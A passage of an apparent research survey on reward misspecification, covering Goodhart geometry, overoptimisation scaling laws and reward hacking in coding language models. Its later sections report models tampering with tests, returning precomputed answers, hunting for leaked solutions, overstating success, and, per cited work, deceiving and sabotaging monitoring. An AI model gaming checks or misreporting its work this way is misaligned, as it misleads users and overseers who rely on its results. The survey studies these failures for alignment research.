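In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that was otherwise calculated the same way. For a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates ranked five rewards sensibly, but they put a shaped copy of the true reward at about 0.90 when its actual distance was zero. The estimate for the opposite of the true reward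 was 1.71. A designer can use estimates this rough to choose between learned rewards, but not to calculate a guaranteed limit on the loss.

These methods also need the true reward, or a good substitute, for comparison, so they are most useful on benchmarks, where researchers know the true reward and want to see which learning methods recover it.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

These limits describe the worst that could happen, but not how training gets there. Often the true return improves at first and gets worse later. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure. The points form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are the points of deterministic policies. A reward is a direction through this solid, and the return rises as a policy moves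 in that direction.

We can draw a two-dimensional version with the robot that cleans the attic with probability x and the kitchen with probability y. The possible pairs (x, y) form a square instead of a solid. The proxy reward is 2 for cleaning the attic and 1 for cleaning the kitchen. The true reward is 2 for the attic but -1 for the kitchen, because the robot scratches the floor there. The angle between the two rewards is about 53 degrees.

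The robot starts at x = y = 0.5, with a proxy return of 1.5 and a true return of 0.5. Training moves it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which is two units of x for each unit of y. It reaches the edge of the square at x = 1, y = 0.75, where the proxy return is 2.75 and the true return is 1.25. The robot now always cleans the attic, so it can raise the proxy further only by moving along the edge and cleaning the kitchen more often. At x = y = 1 the proxy return reaches its maximum of 3, while the true return has fallen to 1.

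If the angle between the rewards is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the true return always rises at first. It can start to fall only when training hits a face and has to turn. Each turn takes training further from the proxy's direction, so each unit of movement gains less proxy return than before, and the true return is more likely to fall. Real learning algorithms follow this path only roughly.

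The picture also explains the sudden jumps. Some corner of the solid is always optimal, and turning the reward slightly usually doesn't change which one. At a critical angle, another corner becomes optimal and the best policy changes completely. In the square this happens when the kitchen's value crosses zero, and in the corridor it happened at a bonus of 2.68.

### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to decide when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward could be up to φ + θ away from the direction of movement. Once that sum passes 90 degrees, the next step might lower the true return. The designer can't see φ directly, but the proxy's gain per unit of movement is its length times cos φ, and φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees exactly when cos φ is less than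 sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert d^{\pi_{i+1}} - d^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

where the length of the proxy counts only the directions in which policies can differ.

In the square, the proxy has length √5 (about 2.24) and sin θ is 0.8, so the threshold is their product, about 1.79. On the first stretch, the proxy return rises by 2.24 per unit, which is above the threshold, so training continues. Moving along the edge would raise it by only 1 per unit, so training stops on reaching the edge, where the true return is highest on the path.

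The rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle, so it can stop training too early. If the true values had been 0.4 for the attic and 2.2 for the kitchen, the angle to the proxy would also have been 53 degrees, and the rule would have stopped training at the same point. The true return there would have been 2.05, but further training would have raised it to 2.6.

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas on small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with proxies that blended the true reward with an unrelated random one. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a carefully chosen example, but the figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail, because designers don't pick their proxies this way. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it also lost between 10 and 44 percent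 of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

A designer would also need to know the angle θ, and might be able to estimate it using an expensive way to judge the true reward, such as expert assessment. If the estimate is too small, the rule can do as badly as ordinary training. The designer would also have to calculate how far each update moves the occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation and is imprecise in a large environment.

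### Rare but enormous errors

Developers of language models penalise KL divergence from the starting model to keep behaviour within the range where the learned reward is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how common very large errors in that reward are.

The proxy reward equals the true reward plus an error. The error is *light-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t eventually shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, such as $e^{-t}$, as t grows. It is *heavy-tailed* if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as 1/t³ does.

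Suppose the error in scoring a response exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A model could answer normally 99 percent of the time and otherwise give one of the rare responses with an error above 1,000. This adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward. The starting model gives such responses with a probability of one in a billion, so the new model gives them ten million times as often. But the KL divergence includes only the logarithm of that ratio, about 16, multiplied by the new model's 1 percent chance of giving such a response. After a small correction for the normal answers, the divergence is about 0.15.

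The model can achieve the same gain with less divergence by exploiting larger errors. If it gives a response with an error above 100,000 one time in 10,000, it still gains at least 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.002. The quality of its ordinary answers doesn't change. With even larger and rarer errors, it can gain any amount of proxy reward for almost no penalty.

With a light tail of $e^{-t}$, the same strategy has a divergence of about 10 in both cases, so choosing rarer responses does not reduce the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the true return grow without limit. This is because a very high score can come from either a very good response or a very large error. When the errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward has a lighter tail,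 it almost always comes from the error.

The χ² penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed would block this strategy, because χ² would be about 100,000 for the first model and 10 million for the second. More generally, the argument behind their bound limits how far the average error can move for a given χ², provided the error has a finite variance.

To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers examined two open ones, based on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that the larger model would wrongly score highly. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would have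 raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a divergence of 13.35.

The light-tailed scores are only mildly reassuring, because both models were small. Sampling is a weak test of the extreme tail, and the search could have missed something. Light-tailed scores also suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Kwa and colleagues' positive result also requires the errors to be independent of the true reward, which they say is probably not the case. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

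Even with heavy tails, the policies in their proof are only some of those that score well, and training may never find them. A designer can also prevent the unlimited gains by capping the reward. But a cap would not have helped in the vacuum example, where the learned reward never exceeded 1.

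## Do more capable learners exploit reward errors more?

The NetHack agent that fooled its success test by hallucinating found a trick that earlier algorithms had missed. A stronger learner explores more behaviours, so it may be more likely to find one where the proxy and the true reward disagree. But it is also better at the intended task, and learners often exploit a loophole because the intended task is too hard, as when the robot hand hovered in front of the camera instead of grasping. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to vary the learner while keeping the reward fixed.

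### Nine wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this in four simulated environments. In the first, an agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. In the second, a COVID simulation with population data from Austin, Texas, the agent raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day. In the third, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes. In the fourth, the agent plays Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

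The researchers wrote nine proxies with three kinds of error. A proxy has the wrong weights if it includes the same goals as the true reward but in the wrong proportions. It has the wrong concept if it measures something else in place of a goal, such as average speed instead of commute time. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right thing in only some of the places or times that matter. The researchers then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. Depending on the environment, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

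| Environment | Proxy | Error | True return as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Fell suddenly |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | Weights | Did not fall |
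| COVID | Leaves out the political cost | Concept | Fell suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | Did not fall |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of expected cost | Concept | Fell gradually |

The true return fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of them, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour at some network size. Pan and colleagues call this switch a *phase transition*.

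### Parking on the ramp

The clearest case is the on-ramp failure that Laidlaw and colleagues later studied, where average speed is the proxy for short commutes. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and the agent's car is on the ramp. If the car merges, the others brake a little and all 21 travel at 12 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 15 metres per second, and the average speed is 20 × 15/21, or about 14.3. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, however long the car waits, because its speed can't fall below zero. Over a 900-metre route, the 20 drivers save 15 seconds each, or 300 seconds in total, so the average commute gets longer once the stopped car is more than 300 seconds late.

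The smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while the larger ones stopped. Pan and colleagues describe capability as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which would mean the larger networks found a policy that the smaller ones missed. But stopping a car takes little skill, and the experiment doesn't show why the smaller networks failed to learn it.

In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also counted the political damage from restricting people who could see few signs of an outbreak. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one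 visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so it did worse on the true reward, which was based on the expected cost to a patient with little money.

A designer might reasonably prefer the larger network's policy in both cases. Laidlaw and colleagues even reversed the roles for insulin, putting cost in the proxy and using health as the true reward. The traffic results are stronger evidence because probably no one would want a car to stay on the ramp.

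Sudden changes are also hard to predict because they may not follow the trend among smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without the true reward by comparing each policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy from a small or medium-sized network. On their measure, guessing scores 50 percent and a perfect detector scores 100. The detectors reached 89 percent on one task, but each scored below 60 percent on at least one other.

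### When greater capability did no harm

Four of the proxies caused no drop in true return as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible and shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. An agent that avoids shooting gives up points for destroying enemies, but larger networks steered better, survived much longer and scored by passing checkpoints, so they did better on both rewards. However, some agents earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

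Pan and colleagues also checked whether the failures came from proxies that were barely related to the true reward. They calculated the correlation between proxy and true returns over 30 runs, once with an agent from the first 1 percent of training and once with the agent that had the highest proxy return. Most correlations were positive, even where reward hacking occurred, though they were lower for the trained agents. Only average speed in the merging task had a negative correlation. Pairs of proxy and true rewards with very high correlations showed no hacking, but a moderately high correlation did not rule it out. A designer who measured the correlation early in training could easily have approved a proxy that later failed.

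The researchers chose the nine proxies to study misspecification, so we can't use them to estimate how often capability makes reward hacking worse in general. But the results show that the effect of capability depends on the task, even when the learning algorithm is the same.

### Longer training, finer control and better information

Network size is only one measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues tried three others, each in one environment. The first was training time. In Riverraid, the proxy that undervalued smooth movement had been harmless for larger networks, but with longer training the true return rose and then fell, the pattern that Karwowski and colleagues explained geometrically. Whether a proxy is safe can therefore depend on which measure of capability increases.

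The researchers varied how precisely the traffic agent could control acceleration by rounding each value to a multiple of some number. Finer control left the proxy return roughly unchanged but lowered the true return. In the COVID simulation, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population. The proxy return again stayed about the same, while the true return fell slightly.

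Pan and colleagues count both results as evidence that more capable agents exploit misspecified rewards more. But if an agent with finer control or better information earns no more proxy reward, it hasn't become better at maximising the proxy. Many policies can have similar proxy returns and very different true returns, and the upgrade may simply have led training to a different one. The results show that an upgrade can do harm, but they are weaker evidence that the agent found a loophole that earns more proxy reward.

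### Learning from a frozen reward

An earlier experiment shows that the effect of more training also depends on whether the reward can change. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without giving them the score. The agents first imitated an expert's play, then trained on a reward learned, like the robot hand's, from comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program acted as the annotator and preferred the clip with the higher game score, so the researchers could measure the true return exactly.

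Normally, the annotator kept comparing new clips while the agent trained. In a separate test, the researchers took the reward model from the end of a successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply as the agent found loopholes, while the game score collapsed.

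The comparisons left room for such loopholes because they recorded which clip was better but not by how much. A choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produced the same label as one between 10 and 100. The learned rewards also matched the score less closely over short periods than over long ones, and an agent could exploit a reward that came at slightly the wrong moment.

An annotator who keeps giving feedback can penalize a loophole as soon as the agent starts using it often. The game score still dropped temporarily in some runs with continuing feedback, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when feedback was frozen. An agent can therefore train for a long time without hacking the reward if corrections keep up with it.

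However, continuing feedback doesn't correct the annotator's mistakes. When people judged clips of Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Letting the ball drop was then sometimes worthwhile for the agent, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

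### Measuring over-optimisation

The true reward for a language model's response is usually a human judgement, and collecting enough judgements to track this reward during optimisation is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

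They optimised with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. For both methods, they measured how far the responses had moved from those of the starting model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

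The gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting model's score is zero, and each method has its own fitted α and β. Roughly, α measures how much optimisation raises the gold score, and β measures how quickly that gain diminishes. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

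For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses, with a gain of 1. With 60,000 responses, d is about 3.16 and the gain is only 0.66, even though the chosen response has a higher proxy score. Halving β would double both the value of d at the peak and the gain there.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. The curve predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

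Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and had smaller values of β, so designers could optimise against them for longer. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The researchers did not find as clean a formula for the effect of data as for the effect of size.

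The curves average over many questions, including a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers from the language model, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score. Among 100, the top answer described a tornado, with a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a lower gold score. Among 30,000, the top answer described a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge, so the gold model is evidently an imperfect substitute for a person.

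Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers might be better in the training data, but not once they become very long. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the error and the true reward are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, half of any increase in the proxy score is a real improvement, so the true reward grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

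Their formula also suggests why fresh feedback helped in Atari. Suppose the designer trains a new reward model k times along the way, so that each one covers a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term, the gain from updating, grows only with the logarithm of k, so each further update helps less. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

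### What later experiments found

Similar curves have since appeared with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the curve from reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic. *RePO* (2025) reports that the same curve fits another such method well, using a different measure of distance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that over-optimisation persists across reinforcement learning, direct training on preferences and selection among responses.

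Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied a formula for the effect of data. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the data can include at most 2M responses. Even a perfect judge could only pick the best of these, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Limiting the KL divergence from the starting model limits the gain in a similar way, so

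$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\text{KL},\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.5, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 41 percent. The formula also indicates how far to optimise. The KL divergence should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since going further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

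They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1 percent for M itself. Log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, so this result supports slow growth more strongly than the exact formula. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model and left training one for future work.

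### More optimisation or a larger learner?

These curves show what happens as one language model moves further from its starting point, not that a larger model would hack the reward more. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and expected the larger one to over-optimise much faster. Instead, the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started with better responses.

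This doesn't contradict the traffic results, because Gao and colleagues compared the two policies at equal distances from their starting points, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents after training. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend or reveal a sudden change at a larger size.

Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that reported trends in reward hacking go in every direction. Pan and colleagues found more of it in more capable agents, Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect, and in the 2024 experiments on direct alignment a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. The smaller models in those experiments relied more on simple features such as length. A more capable model may therefore be less likely to exploit crude reward errors, even if it can find subtler ones.

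In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that the effect depends on whether the judge writes out its reasoning. They trained policies of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to write stories. A 4-billion-parameter language model chose the better story in each pair, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold judge. When the smaller judge gave only its verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. When it wrote out its reasoning first, gold ratings peaked near the end of about 460 training steps for the two smallest policies, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and around step 130 for the largest.

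With that judge, the largest of the four policies still had the highest peak, but larger policies started to get worse after less training. A designer who chose the training time by watching a small policy would have trained the large one for too long.

The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with them reached lower peak gold ratings than policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples was thus a poor guide to the results of optimising against it. The gold ratings also call for caution. In one condition, 94 percent of the stories from the policy at its peak began with the same line, and when another language model compared stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, its preferences were inconclusive.

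Improving the judge can offset the risk from a stronger policy. Raychev and colleagues got the best results for a 4-billion-parameter policy from a verdict-only judge with 14 billion parameters, the largest they tried. This fits the earlier finding that larger proxies withstand more optimisation. The traffic agent's reward was a fixed formula, so it stayed equally wrong as the network grew.

None of this shows what happens when a policy becomes capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.

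## Does reward hacking persist in today's language models?

Reward hacking is common in current language models, particularly when they write software. Developers train these models partly on tasks that a program can grade, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, an answer earns a reward if it matches the known one. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual set-up for software. The developer takes a copy of public code from just before a bug was fixed and gives the model a description of the bug. The reward then depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

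Such a task is an MDP in which the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next step of text or the next command. The developer wants a correct solution, but the model earns the proxy reward by passing the check.

Models can pass a coding task's tests without solving the problem. Some write code that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised outputs. Others alter the tests, or the program that runs them, so that failures count as passes. A model can also look for the reference solution, for instance in a later version of the code that the developer failed to remove.

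A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows why a rare hack can spread quickly. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is the reward and the mean and standard deviation cover that group of answers. Suppose that one answer in 16 passes by tampering with the tests and the other 15 fail. The hack's score is then about 3.9. If eight honest answers had passed as well, its score would have been only 0.88. Training therefore reinforces a hack more than four times as strongly on a problem the model can't otherwise solve.

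### What evaluators have measured

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of leading models on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. It wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, and that disabled part of the timing.

An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked at some point in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different. A model's hacking rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks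 were used to measure it.

The true rates were probably higher, because METR's methods for finding hacks could miss some. METR inspected unusually high scores and had another language model flag suspicious runs. When it compared the two methods on an older model, both found the same two cases, but the flagging model found two more that the score inspection missed, and the score inspection found one that the flagging model missed.

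A language model can describe the intended behaviour, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of racing from which to infer what its designers wanted. After o3 produced its plan for the fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks did follow the user's intention.

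Asking the model not to hack made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports METR's results from running one task 20 times with each of five prompts. The model planned to hack in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 95 percent when told to use methods the designer likely intended, 80 percent when told not to cheat, and 70 percent when told not to reward hack. The rate was also 70 percent when the prompt appealed to the model to help researchers working on Alzheimer's disease. With only 20 runs per prompt, the differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

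Because models receive no reward during an evaluation, METR treats hacking there as evidence that they learned it in training, on tasks similar enough for the behavior to carry over. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, and METR knew of only one who had hacked in a comparable way.

A year later, reward hacking made one model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The result depended mostly on how METR counted the runs in which it detected cheating.

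| Runs with cheating counted as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with solutions it never produced. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it warns that prompt wording can affect such rates. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR did not change its conclusions in response.

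The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero says the models were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been given. He also cites the research group Transluce, which analyzed ordinary coding sessions and found that nearly 2 percent contained severe cases of the model overstating its success or weakening checks on its work.

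The newer evidence doesn't settle whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites one comparison in which they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and another in which they did, except for Anthropic's Claude models. In a third, more capable models hacked less. These comparisons used different tasks and definitions. Unlike the earlier experiments on network size, they also compared finished products that different developers had trained in different ways.

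### Looking for an answer that isn't there

If an evaluation accidentally contains the answer, a model may come across it while doing ordinary work. Gui removed this possibility by deleting all later versions of the code, blocking the network and making the environment read-only. Gui then had eight models, including versions of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, plan repairs to three large open-source projects, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Each model attempted each of 20 tasks three times. Gui had chosen tasks on which repeated attempts only sometimes succeeded, so the tasks were close to the limit of what such models can do.

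On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models searched for the answer. The models typically began with an honest attempt. When it stalled, they looked for later versions in the project's history, then deleted data in the version-control system, then other copies on the machine. More models tended to search on harder tasks. In one run, a GLM model recalled that a fix existed and tried to download it. After every attempt failed, it worked out a fix by analysing the code.

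Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it can't confirm the cause. Some of the searches are also ambiguous. For example, listing the installed software falls in the most severe category, but Gui accepts that on one task this was probably ordinary engineering.

Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing suspicious on that task apart from inspecting packages. But Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, of 731 runs of a version of the same model. An auditing model classified 63 percent of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Both results can be right because the tests differed. Cursor's left solutions available in the project history and on the web, while Gui's had none to find, and the instructions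 and software were also different. A lack of suspicious behavior in a sealed environment is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves where answers are available.

### When hacking takes over during training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded how reward hacking develops during training, using 325 runs with 33 combinations of settings. They trained two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In most runs, a model could earn full reward by supplying its own weak test, and in the rest by passing only the examples shown in the problem.

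The onset of hacking is defined here as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach that point sooner. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same training recipe, so a developer who tries a recipe only once may get a misleading result.

Hacking became dominant earlier when the model wrote more answers to each problem. Training can't reinforce a hack until the model produces it. If one answer in 100 is a hack, the chance of getting at least one is about 15 percent in a group of 16 answers and 47 percent in a group of 64.

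Putting the easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the hard problems are left for late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. The GRPO formula supports this explanation, since a hack gets its largest boost when every other answer in the group fails.

They also built a simulator that tracks the chance of a correct answer, a hack or some other failure on each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the median onset of hacking for eight recipes with the larger model. The average error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. They designed orderings of the problems by hand and used the simulator to select four, which delayed onset by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four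 standard orderings. However, the simulator can only model loopholes that someone can already detect, and both language models were far smaller than commercial ones.

### What else a model learns from hacking

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that had learned to hack their rewards during training. According to Rogero, those models also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed these behaviours from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

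When Anthropic told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*, the wider misbehaviour lessened. The idea is that a model with permission to hack is still following instructions, so training does not reinforce disobedience. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works, and that later work found gaps in it. It also doesn't repair the reward, since the model can go on hacking with permission.

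Another remedy is to forbid hacking in the training prompt. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on programming problems with a test program that the models could fool. Their five prompts ranged from requesting hacking to prohibiting it. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. With all four models, the share of answers that passed the faulty tests rose during training, while the share that passed a stricter test stayed near zero. Under prompts that discouraged hacking, the models' written reasoning often omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate.

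Hacking can also spread without further training. Hu and colleagues showed other models ten programs from an agent that had learned to interfere with how the tests reported failures. They counted a new program as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the faulty tests and failed the strict test. By that standard, 84.9 percent of the programs Claude Opus 4.7 wrote were hacks, compared with 17.4 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5. When the example programs used a cruder trick, Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 18.6 percent. The researchers suggest that the first trick looked like ordinary testing code, so other models could adopt it as part of the task. Having an agent review the code reduced the number of hacks, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

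### Paying for steps instead of answers

Other hacks come from rewards that developers add to speed up learning, rather than from the check on the final answer. A long solution may contain dozens of steps, and a single reward at the end does little to identify which of them helped. Developers can therefore reward each step, often using a *process reward model*, a second model trained to score steps. These step rewards are shaping rewards, and they can fail the same way as the bicycle's bonus for progress.

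In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model on solutions whose steps people had marked right or wrong, then used it to train other models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they added up the rewards for a solution's steps, as reinforcement learning normally does, training collapsed by its 25th step. By the 80th, the average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30.

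The process reward model gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem and negative scores to wrong steps in the solution. The trained model learned to discuss problems without solving them. Summing the step scores encourages this because every extra step with a positive score raises the total.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the score of the worst step. In practice, they multiplied each step's reward by a weight:

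$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. Suppose a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, which add up to 1.2. Another step of discussion scoring 0.9 would raise the sum to 2.1, but the lowest score would still be −0.5, so the extra step would add nothing to the reward.

This change delayed hacking until about training step 270, when the model began to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." The process reward model scores each step without using what follows, so its scores did not reflect the absence of a solution. Adding checked final answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave an average benchmark score of 53.3, compared with 49.3 for step rewards alone and 48.3 for checked answers alone. But these scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't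 show what happened to a run after it began to hack.

The answer checker also had weaknesses. In a run with doubled step rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five steps.

### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

An earlier proposal, *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), is closer to potential-based shaping. It rewards each step for how much that step changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. To estimate that chance, a separate model, the *prover*, completes the solution from each point.

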